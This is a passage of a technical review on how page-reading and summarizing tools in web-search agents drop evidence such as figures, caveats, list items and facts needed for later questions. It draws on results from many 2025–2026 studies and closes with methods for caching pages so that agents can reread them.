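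The 42.7% measures lost passages rather than lost facts. Two passages that state the same fact count separately, so the agent may have known what an undelivered passage contained. Part of the loss comes from the limit of one passage per document. On the museum's page, the table, the footnote and the sentence about Ingrid Dahl could all be supporting passages, but a single call to this extractor would deliver at most one. A larger reader model that can return several passages would probably do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

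A stronger model still leaves out evidence when the length limit is tight. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, had gpt-6-luna judge which sentences in a paragraph were needed to answer a question, and kept the top quarter. The 300 paragraphs had 6 to 20 sentences each, so two to five sentences remained. The kept sentences included 50% of those that annotators had marked as evidence for that question, compared with 25% for a random choice. Using only the kept sentences, the same model judged candidate answers with 77% accuracy, compared with 89% with the full paragraph and 67% after random deletion.

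LLMLingua-2, which deletes single words without looking at the question, did better than this selection of whole sentences in all four comparisons with gpt-6-luna, although one of the differences could be due to chance. A few whole sentences may not capture evidence spread over a paragraph. The comparisons used short texts rather than web pages, and an extract-by-goal tool usually has room for several paragraphs. But the same problem occurs when a page has more relevant passages than the extract can hold.

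*Needle in the Web* (2025) describes a similar loss in a web agent. The agent's search tool split each page into pieces and returned only those that contained some of the search engine's preview text. The right page sometimes appeared in the search results, but the agent didn't give it as its answer. The test asked agents to find a page that met several conditions, and a piece that matches the preview may not mention all of them.

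### Putting an omitted passage back

Tracing shows that passages go missing, but not whether they would have helped the agent. Qian and colleagues tested this by replaying the agent's saved tool calls up to the first extraction that left out some of the available supporting passages. They then continued the search with two copies of the agent. One copy received the original response. The other received a response in which an omitted supporting passage replaced the passage chosen from the same page. The query, the retrieved pages and the number of passages were the same for both copies, and both searched freely from there.

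In 30 of the 55 such pairs, the original response contained no supporting passage, and in the other 25 it contained some. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Original response | Pairs | Success, original | Success, passage replaced | Difference in points | Later searches, original | Later searches, passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 30 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 16.7 (3.3 to 33.3) | 10.73 | 3.87 |
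| Some support | 25 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | about 8.5 | about 9.4 |
| All pairs | 55 | 74.5% | 83.6% | 9.1 (−1.8 to 20.0) | 9.71 | 6.40 |

(The search counts for "some support" follow from the other two rows. A search here means a step of the agent that contains at least one search call.)

When the original response had nothing useful in it, one better passage from the same page cut later searches by 64%, or 6.87 searches, with an interval from 2.87 to 11.73. This result is firmer than the gain in correct answers because it appeared in both groups of questions that the researchers combined. The gain was five more correct answers out of 30, all from the 19 pairs in the original group, where success rose from 57.9% to 84.2%. In the 11 pairs added later, success stayed at 72.7%. The researchers combined the groups after seeing both runs, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

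When the original response already had some support, the replacement brought no net gain. These agents already succeeded 88% of the time, which left little to improve. The replacement may also have removed one useful passage to make room for another from the same page.

The replacement passages came from a process that knew the correct answer, so no real reader could choose them as reliably. The experiment therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much choosing better passages can help at one point in a search. For tool builders, it suggests that the most damaging failure occurs when the reader extracts nothing useful from a page that had the evidence. The agent then searches elsewhere for evidence it had already found. Qian and colleagues responded by building an agent that controls its own extraction.

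### Missing figures

In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe finding this problem while developing an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own papers. To save tokens, the original design used a model to summarize each retrieved passage before passing it to the answering model. The summaries left out the numbers needed to answer the questions. The answering model declined to answer when this information was missing, so the fault appeared as more abstentions rather than more wrong answers.

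Removing the summaries improved accuracy far more than better search did. Accuracy was 49.7% with summaries, 82% in a test with unsummarized full text, and 86.4% with the reading tool that replaced the old design. A new retrieval model raised the share of relevant papers found among the top ten results from 44% to 73%, but it raised accuracy by only 7.5 points because the right paper had usually been among the candidates already.

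That tool is itself a kind of reader. It gives a model the whole paper and the question in one call, and returns either an answer with the exact sentence that supports it or a report that the paper doesn't contain the answer. The full text, typically 15,000 to 35,000 tokens, never enters the main model's context. The result therefore counts against summarizing a passage before asking a question about it, but hardly counts against extract-by-goal tools that return verbatim evidence.

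The size of the gain is specific to this system. The old design summarized passages and the new one reads entire papers, so some of the improvement may come from the additional text. The 199 questions come from LitQA2, a multiple-choice test on biology papers, and one of the system's models could answer 39% of them without reading anything. Fischer and colleagues also used a single collection of papers, which the system could supplement with web searches in some tests.

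Summaries of long conversations fail in much the same way. In *LatentPress* (2026), models that read only a summary of a user's earlier conversations were good at declining questions about things the user had never mentioned. But on questions about dates, or about facts from several conversations, the smaller models scored between 1.6% and 4.1%. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarizing discards specific values, edge cases and exceptions first. Its example is a summary that describes the cancer drug erlotinib as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements that distinguish those enzymes.

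It is better for the reader model to abstain than to give a wrong number, but the web agent may then conclude that the page doesn't give the figure, as it may when a page is cut off without notice.

### Missing caveats

Most of the evidence on caveats comes from summarizing in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

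- It dropped the quantity or group that a finding applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a past result into the present tense.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

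Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, both under a plain request for a summary and under a prompt that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

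Across the study, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that one appears divided by the chance that it doesn't). On full medical articles, these odds were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* (interval 3.06 to 7.70).

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and they differ so much from one another that the rates are a poor guide to how a current reader model would perform. The measure is also strict, since it counts changing "did not result in" to "does not" as broadening a claim, although many people would hardly notice the change. And the models were summarizing whole texts, not looking for something an agent had asked about.

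A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that the models it surveyed gave too much credence to general statements without a quantity, which may be why they write so many of them.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, show that missing caveats can change what a second model concludes. They took 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports of large American companies and had a model reduce each one to about 4% of its length. They split the originals into single facts and classed each as a headline result, routine background or context (the caveats, comparisons and offsetting factors that help a reader interpret a result). Context made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% of those in the summaries.

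Two other models then judged whether each text was good or bad news for the company's shares. With summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, the judgment differed from the one based on the full report in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the full report. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgment, 37% of the judgments returned to the original. Adding the same number of background or randomly chosen facts restored only 16–19%, so the recovery came mostly from the specific facts added, not the extra length.

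It also helped to give the summarizing model a more specific prompt to keep the comparison, caveat, offsetting signal or qualifier that made each point interpretable. The summaries stayed almost the same length, but the share of changed judgments fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. For transcripts of investor calls, where the summaries had already kept more of the context, it fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a smaller test, the researchers let the summaries grow from 5 to 40 bullet points, and even the longest changed far more judgments than rereading did.

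The judgments came from models, not analysts, and a summary at 4% is shorter than most extracts. For example, an extract of 1,500 tokens is 12.5% of the museum's page. Still, the two studies together suggest that a general instruction to be accurate or complete, such as "Do not omit important details" in the reader's prompt of *Search More, Think Less*, may do nothing. Naming the kinds of text to keep, such as footnotes, units, date ranges, sample sizes and words like "estimated", leaves fewer choices to the model.

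The reader's conclusions can also depend on which part of a document it receives. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model took a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher. If the pattern is common, a tool that cuts long papers after a few thousand tokens will tend to keep the confident abstract and drop the more cautious discussion. A goal such as "what did the study find?" also directs the reader to the abstract.

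### A correct answer with parts missing

Suppose the agent's goal is to find the tonnage of the ferry launched in 1931. A reader model could return any of these extracts from the museum's page:

| Extract | What the agent can tell from it |
|---|---|
| "The ferry launched in 1931 is the Maren, at 780 gross tons." | A name and a figure |
| "Maren, Tolvik Yard, 1931, 780*" | That the figure has a note, but not what the note is |
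| The same row, the note that the figure is an estimate, and "the only one of five ferries in the table launched in 1931" | That the figure is uncertain, and that no other ferry in the table fits |

All three extracts give the right ship and the right number, so a test that checks only the answer would pass them all. The footnote was relevant to this goal because it qualifies the figure the agent asked for. An agent that received only the first extract would report an estimate as a measurement.

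The other rows matter because "The ferry launched in 1931" implies that there is only one, and the agent can't check this from the Maren's row alone. If the table had listed a second ferry from that year, a reader model that stopped at the first match would have produced the same extract. The third extract confirms in about a dozen words that the Maren is the only one, without copying the other rows.

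### Lists and counts

Omissions do the most damage when the answer is a list or a number of things. Take the 57% delivery recall from BrowseComp-Plus as the chance that any one passage arrives, and treat the passages as independent. If three passages all state the answer to a simple question, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.43³ ≈ 92%

If each of the three instead names one item on a list, the agent needs all of them, and the chance is

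0.57³ ≈ 19%

A reader is less likely to miss a fact that the page repeats, but a list is incomplete if the reader misses even one item. If a reader kept each relevant row 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would return a complete list of 20 only 36% of the time. Real omissions aren't independent, since a reader that recognizes a table will often copy all of it, but longer lists are still harder to extract completely.

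An incomplete list is also harder to notice than a missing number. When a number is missing, the answering model can detect that it has nothing to report, as happened in MuninAI. But if an agent asks which ferries Tolvik Yard built and receives only the Maren, the answer looks complete. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes this problem in a system asked how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. The system missed one relevant piece of text because it ranked too low. Longer reasoning didn't help, because the system stopped searching once it had some of the evidence.

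Tests of web agents on large tables show the same pattern. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) asked twenty agents to list every member of a set, such as the clubs in a league, and fill in details for each. In one typical result, an agent scored 92.8 for the items but 53.7 for complete rows, and neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports a recall of 79.7% for single items and 55.8% for rows on a similar benchmark, where one wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for lists. If each of five cells is right 90% of the time, only 59% of the rows are entirely right.

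Neither test separates pages the agents never found from details they lost after opening a page. *See and Remember* (2026) comes closer. It classifies a web agent's failures and finds that missing key information remained a problem even when the agent had visited the correct pages. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of collecting many fine details in a limited context.

For a single page, a reader model can avoid some of the trouble by doing the count, since it has the whole table. It could report that Tolvik Yard built two of the five ferries. But a bare count is hard to combine with other sources. If a shipping register lists three ferries from the same yard, the agent can't determine whether the yard built three, four or five in all, because the count doesn't identify which ferries are also in the register. For questions about how many, the extract should therefore name the items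 and let the agent or a program count them.

A page tool should return small tables whole. The museum's table has five rows and takes up perhaps 150 tokens, a tenth of a 1,500-token extract. When a table is too long for that, the tool can state how much it left out, with a line such as "2 of 5 rows returned". Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. A program should count the rows, because a reader model that overlooked a row would probably leave it out of the total as well.

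## Evidence that becomes relevant later in the search

An extract can contain everything the agent asked for and still lack something the agent needs a few steps later. For example, if the agent asks which ferry was launched in 1931, the extract may name the Maren but not its designer, whom the agent later needs to identify.

The current question is the one the agent is trying to answer when the tool condenses the page. A later question is one that comes up afterwards, which the agent has to answer from the extract unless it reopens the page.

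### Why one extract can't serve every question

The extract z = f(x, g) depends on the page x and the goal g, but not on the later question. A second page could be identical to the museum's except that it names Olav Brekke as the Maren's designer. The goal "find the ferry launched in 1931" would produce the same extract from both pages. An agent that tries to name the designer from this extract alone would give the same answer for both pages, and would be wrong about at least one.

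*Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. If two equally likely histories produce the same condensed text but require different answers later, no reader of that text can be right more than half the time. A longer extract makes such overlaps rarer, but it would have to record every fact on the page to answer every possible later question. For N independent facts with d possible values each, that takes at least N log₂ d bits.

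Few searches need every fact, and *Context Compaction Theory* proves that the shortest sufficient summary depends on which questions may follow. If the agent will only ask for launch years, a summary containing five names and five years is enough. But in a web search, neither the agent nor the tool can be sure what the agent will ask next.

Many reader prompts make this worse by excluding anything beyond the current question. The prompt in *Search More, Think Less* tells the reader model to ignore "unrelated or tangential content". *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which requires evidence that directly answers the search query or, if there is none, the reply "No useful information". Suppose the query is "who designed the ferry launched in 1931?" and a page has the table of ferries, which gives the ferry's name, Maren, but no designer. Under this rule the reader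 model should reply "No useful information", although the agent needs the name for its next search.

The query "which ferry was launched in 1931?" would have returned the ferry's name. So adding the overall question to the goal helps only if the prompt also includes an instruction to return partial evidence, such as a name that could lead to the answer.

### Documents that lead to the next query

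A page with the table but no designer would be a bridge document, which leads the agent to its next useful query but doesn't help answer the question by itself. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tried to measure how common such documents are. They used HotpotQA, whose questions typically combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. It read a passage that gave Linda Lingle's name and her years in office, 2002 to 2010, but not her party. The agent put her name into its next query and found the party.

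The experiment worked as follows:

1. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,000 questions with at most four searches each. Every search put up to ten documents, each a single Wikipedia paragraph, into its context.
2. The researchers deleted one of the documents the agent had read and reran the search from that point. They repeated this for every document.
3. They compared each new run with the original by the quality of the answer, the quality of the next query's results and the number of turns. They rescaled the three differences, added them up and counted a deletion as harmful if the total was worse than no change.
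4. Separately, they gave each document and the original question to a model with no history and checked whether the document improved its answer.

The model in step 4 is in much the same position as a page reader, which also judges a text against a stated question without knowing the rest of the search. These are the results for 23,322 observations:

| | Deleting it harmed the search | Deleting it did no harm |
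|---|---|---|
| Document improved the answer of the model without history | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Document didn't improve it | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, close to zero, so a document's value to a reader without history barely predicted its value to the agent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues class the 35.7% as bridge documents. When they replaced the reader's judgment with two search-ranking scores, the share was 27.2% among the 41% of observations where the two scores agreed.

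Both percentages may include documents unlike the Lingle passage, which supplied a name for the next query. A document was counted if it was unhelpful by itself but harmful to delete. Any deletion can also change an agent's path by chance, for better or worse, and on average answers improved very slightly after a deletion. Some of the 8,331 cases are therefore probably due to chance.

The measure of usefulness is also badly skewed. Only 3.3% of the documents improved the answer of the model without history, because most paragraphs contain at most half of what a HotpotQA question needs. Deleting a document did harm in 36.9% of cases. If the two measures were unrelated, 96.7% × 36.9%, or 35.6%, of the documents would count as bridges, which is almost exactly the observed share. The same calculation for the ranking scores gives 27.1%. The bridge percentages therefore add little to the finding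 that the measures are unrelated.

Some direct evidence supports the role of names. Names that distinguished the supporting documents from the rest appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, versus 1.5% for names found only in other documents. But names from bridge documents were no more likely to reappear than names from useless ones (3.2% versus 4.5%, under a stricter definition of harm).

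The experiment used one small agent and removed whole documents, whereas a page reader may drop most of a page and still keep the name that matters. But the questions may make bridges look less important than they are in a hard web search. *RCER* (2026) reports that a single query finds 97.7% of the supporting passages in HotpotQA, compared with about 80% in two other sets of multi-step questions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also kept only questions whose supporting articles all appeared in the first 50 results when the question itself was used as the search query.

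Longer chains make it harder to recognize a needed passage. In *SAG2* (2026), a model judged which passages a question required. The share of required passages that it scored but ranked too low to use rose from 2.0% for two-step questions to 11.1% for four-step questions. A passage at the end of a chain states a fact about someone or something the question doesn't mention, so a reader can recognize that the passage is needed only if it already has the name, as with the sentence about Ingrid Dahl.

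### Several questions about one text

Yao and colleagues measured the loss on later questions more directly. They tested sentence selection on 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, which has several questions about each text. They treated the first question about a paragraph as the current one. A method condensed the paragraph, in most cases for that question, and gpt-6-luna then answered all the questions from the condensed text.

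There were 3,355 questions with 17,895 candidate answers. Rejecting every candidate would score 55.6%, so even a poor method gets more than half right.

The methods kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the sentences or, in a further comparison, exactly 25% or 50% of the tokens. The baseline deleted text at random to the same length. Any quarter of a paragraph will contain some of the evidence for later questions by chance, so a method helps with those questions only if it beats this baseline.

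One paragraph describes the poet Pushkin. The current question was whether he was a published and recognized author, and selection kept the two sentences that answer it. A later question was what happened to him in 1820. Selection had removed the sentence containing the answer, a transfer away from the capital, and the model rejected that answer. Random deletion happened to keep the sentence, and the model accepted the answer.

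The table gives accuracy with a quarter of the tokens. With the full paragraph, gpt-6-luna scored about 89% on both kinds of question.

| Text given to the model | Current question | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Sentences selected for the current question | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| Summary for the current question, by qwen3.8-flash | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| Summary for the current question, by gpt-6.1-sol | 89.2% | 69.1% |
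| Summary for unknown later questions, by qwen3.8-flash | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Summary for unknown later questions, by gpt-6.1-sol | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Words kept by LLMLingua-2 | 80.9% | 80.7% |

Selecting sentences for the current question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points (95% interval 9.1 to 13.8) but made no detectable difference on later questions (−0.4 points, interval −1.5 to 0.6).

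The summaries written for the current question are the closest match to what an extract-by-goal tool returns. They worked about as well as the full paragraph for answering that question, and a developer who tested only that question would have ranked them first. On later questions, qwen3.8-flash's summaries did worse than random deletion by 2.9 points (1.8 to 4.0), and gpt-6.1-sol's did no better than random deletion, within the margin of error. Qwen's summaries used only about 70% of the permitted length, which may explain part of the gap between the two models.

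When prompted to write for unknown later questions instead, the same models scored 10 to 13 points lower on the current question and 10 to 11 points higher on the later ones. The prompt alone therefore considerably affects which questions a summary can help answer.

LLMLingua-2, which ignores the question, beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points on later questions (11.3 to 13.6). It removes words such as "the" and "of" first, so it kept 48% of the content words in the evidence for later questions, while random sentence deletion kept 26%. In an exploratory comparison at equal shares of content words, the lead shrank to 7.3 points. The choice of words matters too, since keeping random words was only 1.2 points better than keeping random sentences.

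### When current and later needs overlap

The average for later questions combines two opposite effects. About a third of the later MultiRC questions shared at least one evidence sentence with the current question. Selection raised accuracy on these by 4.3 points and lowered it on the rest by 2.9 points. The table compares MultiRC with two other collections in which the researchers kept a quarter of the sentences. FEVER has claims about Wikipedia articles, and Evidence Inference has claims about clinical trial results.

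| | MultiRC | FEVER | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later questions that share evidence with the current one | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Gain over random deletion, shared evidence | 4.3 points | 25.8 points | 21.4 points |
| Gain over random deletion, separate evidence | −2.9 points | 0.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Separate evidence kept by selection | 18% | 22% | 46% |
| Separate evidence kept by random deletion | 25% | 24% | 25% |

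In Evidence Inference, selection helped even when the later claim depended on different sentences, contrary to Yao and colleagues' prediction. Every claim has the same form, that one treatment differed significantly from another in some outcome. The sentences that report results probably resemble one another, so a model that selects sentences about one result also keeps others. Similarly, a reader model that copies the museum's whole table to answer a question about the Maren also helps with a later question about the Sandpiper.

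On these articles, selection also beat LLMLingua-2 by 12.2 points on later claims when each kept roughly a quarter of the text, though the selected sentences were slightly longer in total. When each kept half of the text, the difference in score was too small to detect.

Across the groups in the experiment, accuracy was about 0.37 points higher for each additional percentage point of evidence kept. Yao and colleagues repeated the test with a different current question for each text. This relation predicted the new gains with an average error of 3.4 points, though one prediction was off by 9.5.

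In another test, the model received two texts with the same number of sentences, one with the evidence for a later claim and one without. The evidence raised accuracy by 50.0 points on FEVER and 17.8 points on Evidence Inference, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between kept evidence and accuracy.

On the museum's page, extraction is therefore fairly likely to keep the answer to the later question about the Maren's tonnage, which needs the same row as the current question, plus the footnote. It is much more likely to lose the answer to the question about the designer, which shares no evidence with the current one.

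### Exact identifiers

A browsing agent often needs an exact string later, such as a serial number or a web address. Yao and colleagues tested this with τ-bench, a set of recorded conversations in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer of an online shop. The current question was which identifier, such as an order number, the agent needed for its next tool call, and the later questions were about the identifiers it needed for subsequent calls.

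There were 390 conversation states with 837 later questions. With a quarter of the tokens kept, the results for gpt-6-luna were:

| Method | Correct on later questions | Later identifiers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 44.9% | 42.4% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 48.9% | 52.3% |
| Selection for the current question | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Full text | 91.0% | 100% |

Selection led random deletion by 22.3 points (15.1 to 28.9), while LLMLingua-2's lead of 4.0 points could be due to chance. Successive calls in one customer's case probably draw on the same few records, so whatever helps with the next call often helps with the one after. The model answered 85.9% of the later questions correctly when the identifier survived and 18.9% when it didn't. Someone who had seen only the MultiRC results might have chosen LLMLingua-2 for this kind of agent, where it does little better than random deletion.

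### Right answers without evidence

The large gains on FEVER need a closer look because the model could label a claim correctly even after a method had deleted the evidence for it. Yao and colleagues therefore added the option "not enough info" and scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they counted the claim's original label as correct. In the second, they counted "not enough info" as correct if all the evidence was gone, and excluded claims that had kept only part of their evidence.

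Selection beat random deletion by 25.2 points on the first score but trailed it by 1.0 point on the second, a difference well within the margin of error. Selection left more evidence in the text but did not make the model better at judging what the text supported.

The model labelled later claims correctly 21.0 points more often with LLMLingua-2 than with random sentence deletion, but this result raises a similar doubt. When at most a fifth of the evidence's content words remained, the model still labelled 56.0% of the true claims as supported, compared with 26.8% after random sentence deletion. The scattered words may have been enough to suggest the answer, or the model may have learned the facts from Wikipedia in training. An agent that has to cite its sources can't rely on either, because the extract contains no passage that a person could check.

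### Corrections and delays

A later event can also change which parts of a page matter. Zhang tested this with 24 pairs of artificial event logs. For example, the current value might be X in both logs of a pair, while the previous value was A in one log and B in the other. If a later event withdraws X, the correct answer becomes A for the first log and B for the second. With a DeepSeek model, a memory that kept only the latest values gave the right answer in all 96 trials before the later event, but in only 32 after it. A memory that also kept older valid values gave the right answer in all 96 trials both before and after the event.

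Something similar can happen on the web. Suppose the museum's page gave both an old and a revised tonnage for the Maren, and the extract kept only the revised one. If the agent later finds a notice withdrawing the revision, it needs the old figure. So when a page gives several versions of a value, it is worth asking the reader model for all of them with their dates.

The logs were artificial and the memory was a simple program written for their format, so the scores don't predict how a page reader would do. One of Zhang's follow-up tests applies more generally. In it, some records became relevant to the current question only when a later event referred to them. The program had kept all eight records it needed, but only because it broke ties alphabetically. After Zhang gave the records random names, it had what it needed in only 94 of 320 variants. Developers can write a rule to protect older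 values, but not records whose importance nobody can foresee. With four times the space, a corrected version of the program kept all eight.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, separate two reasons why condensed text fails later. The text may be too short for the facts, or the model that wrote it may have chosen the wrong ones. They compare an agent's decisions with the full history, with the text the model wrote, and with the best text of the same length that it could produce in hindsight:

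total loss = (loss with hindsight text − loss with full history) + (loss with written text − loss with hindsight text)

The first term is the loss caused by the length limit, and the second, called write-time regret, is the loss caused by the model's choices about what to write. In text-based cooking games, 128-token notes were enough to win nearly every game if they contained the right facts. Notes written by language models led to wins in at most 17% of games, so almost all of the loss came from the models' choices.

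The loss also grew with the number of steps between seeing a fact and needing it. When the gap was one to four steps, the model's choices reduced the probability of the right action by a factor of about 1.8 on average. When the gap was ten steps or more, they reduced it by a factor of 6 to 10.

These agents rewrote their notes at every step, so a fact had to survive many rewrites. An extract, however, stays unchanged in the context once the tool returns it. The delay does more harm if the program later compacts the context, or if a reader model rewrites its findings after each segment of a long page, as NestBrowse's does.

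### How often agents go back

The tests with several questions per text use short documents or recorded conversations, and their questions don't depend on the extract, as they would in a live search. An agent that receives the Maren's row is likely to ask about the Maren next, so later questions may overlap with the extract more often than in MultiRC. But an agent whose extract omitted the name can't ask about it, so its later questions won't reveal the omission. A typical extract is also a smaller fraction of its source than the 25% in most of these tests.

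Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, provide some evidence from live agents. Their agents could replace part of their history with a summary, and the program archived the original for later retrieval. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved archived material after 19% of these compactions, Kimi K3 after 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3%. GPT also compacted most heavily, which gave it more reason to go back. The figures are lower bounds, and they can't include facts that an agent needed but didn't know it had seen.

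Part of the loss that Qian and colleagues traced on BrowseComp-Plus may also be of this kind. The search tool handled one query at a time, so it could easily pass over a passage about a condition in the question that the agent hadn't yet investigated, in favor of one that matched the query.

An agent can judge relevance early without losing much evidence. The agent in *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026) answers questions about slide decks and judges each page's relevance as it arrives. It found every page it needed for 81.9% of the questions and still had them all at the end for 78.4%. Its training examples came only from runs that had covered every needed page.

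### Leaving room for later questions

A tool can try to guess what the agent will ask next. In one of the τ-bench tests, a model wrote ten likely later questions, and a program chose the set S of text pieces that maximized

F(S) = Σ_q w_q [1 − Π_{u∈S} (1 − p(u, q))]

Here p(u, q) is the estimated probability that answering question q requires piece u, and w_q is the question's weight. The current question had a weight of 0.5, and the ten guesses had 0.05 each. The term in brackets grows little once S covers a question well, so the program spreads its choices over several questions.

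Compared with selection for the current question alone, this raised accuracy on later questions by 12.8 points (5.2 to 20.8) but lowered accuracy on the current question by 10.6 points. About half of the gain came because the model declined fewer questions.

The trade-off is less severe when the current answer is short. The Maren's row and footnote take up perhaps 60 of the 1,500 tokens in an extract, which leaves plenty of room for other text. On MultiRC, Yao and colleagues filled half of the space with sentences selected for the current question and the rest with words chosen by LLMLingua-2. This mixture scored 82.2% on the current question and 76.5% on later ones, better than sentence selection on both. On the τ-bench conversations, it scored 10.4 points lower than sentence selection on later questions, so keeping exact identifiers requires a different way to fill the second half.

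Developers who know the subject can name the facts to keep. Shen and Li added a prompt rule to keep facts such as the locations of food, tools and appliances. With notes of 256 tokens, the agent won 40% of games when it needed the facts soon and 22% when it needed them after 40 extra steps. With a plain summary prompt, it won 20% and 2%, respectively. For a tool that mostly reads pages about ships, a similar rule might list names, builders, designers, dates and registration numbers.

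A general web tool can't have a rule for every subject, but it can use the answer it has just found. Once the reader model has identified the Maren, a program could add every sentence on the page that contains "Maren". Ten sentences of 25 words would take about 330 tokens and would include the one about Ingrid Dahl. The method is untested, and it would miss a sentence that refers to the Maren only as "the ship". But it would take little compute, because it needs no second model call, and it fits the common case in which the agent's next question is about what it has just found.

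## Keeping pages so that they can be read again

An extract that leaves out the Maren's designer does little harm if the agent can go back and query the museum's page for the name. To allow this, a tool has to keep the full text on disk and put only the short extract in the agent's context. The museum's page takes up about 48 KB, so 100 pages of that size need less than 5 MB of disk space, and they use none of the model's context until the agent retrieves them.

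### Four ways back to the text

| Method | What the tool keeps | How a missing detail reaches the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch again | The address | The agent repeats the call with a new goal | The page may have changed or disappeared |
| Cache the page | The full text | The agent makes the same call, and the tool reads its own copy | The copy can go out of date |
| Keep a pool of deferred passages | Passages it found but didn't show | A program scores the pool again, or the agent searches it | The pool lacks whatever an earlier step threw away |
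| Attach a pointer | The full text, and the place in it that each extract came from | The agent opens the source at that place | The detail may be elsewhere on the page |

These methods work well together. For example, a tool might cache every page and end each extract with the page's identifier and the line numbers of its evidence. Line numbers for the Maren's row would not take the agent straight to the footnote much further down, but the agent could search the cached page for the asterisk to find it.

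Sending the museum's page to the reader model again costs about 0.9 cents at Gemini 3.8 Flash's list price, and the designer's name adds only a few tokens to the agent's context. The tool should store the text before cutting it to a maximum length, because otherwise the cached copy will lack the same text that the first reading missed. Storing the HTML as well lets a different converter recover a table that the first one dropped.

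### Changed pages and dead links

Most pages stay the same during a search of a few minutes, but pages with prices, sports results or news may change. A site may also refuse a second request because the agent has already sent too many. Some sites return an error page with a code that signals success, and a reader model could then report that the original page doesn't contain the information. Caching each page until the search ends avoids these problems when the agent needs to read it again.

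If the tool fetches a page again, it can compare the new text with the stored copy. If they differ, it should report this to the agent with the dates of both versions. The agent probably needs the newer version for a share price, but it needs the version it quoted to check a quotation. If the page has disappeared, the stored copy may be the only source left, although a public web archive sometimes has a copy from another date.

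The stored copy is also useful after the search. Suppose the museum changes the Maren's tonnage from 780 to 810 a month later. Someone who checks the agent's answer against the live page would think the agent had misread it, unless the tool had kept the passage and the date. However, Yao and colleagues point out that keeping everything creates privacy and retention obligations, which matter most when an agent reads pages behind a login.

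Most experiments on rereading use fixed collections or recorded conversations, so they provide little evidence of how often a second fetch fails on the live web.

### Short notes that lead back to the source

An early system of this kind was ReadAgent, which Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, built for a model that could read only 8,000 tokens at a time. It works in three steps:

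1. The model divides a long text into "pages" by choosing natural places to pause.
2. It shortens each page to a gist, and the program labels the gist with the page number.
3. Given a question and all the gists, the model names the pages it wants to reread. Their original text replaces the gists, and the model answers.

On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles, ReadAgent did better with up to two reread pages per question than the same model did with the full article, and it processed 20.4% fewer words. But QuALITY has about nine questions per article, so the gists are written once and used many times. Dividing and shortening a text takes at least two passes over it, so an agent with a single question about a page would not process fewer words this way.

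The gists also work as a table of contents, much like VistaHop's summaries of a page's main content, but with an entry for every section.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, add a small model, called the router, that determines whether rereading is necessary. Their system, TierMem, stores conversations as pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes summaries with pointers to those pages. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant summaries. If the router classifies them as insufficient, the system opens the linked pages first and then searches the rest.

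These are the results on the 1,540 questions of LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations:

| Text used | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Router decides | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Original text always | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

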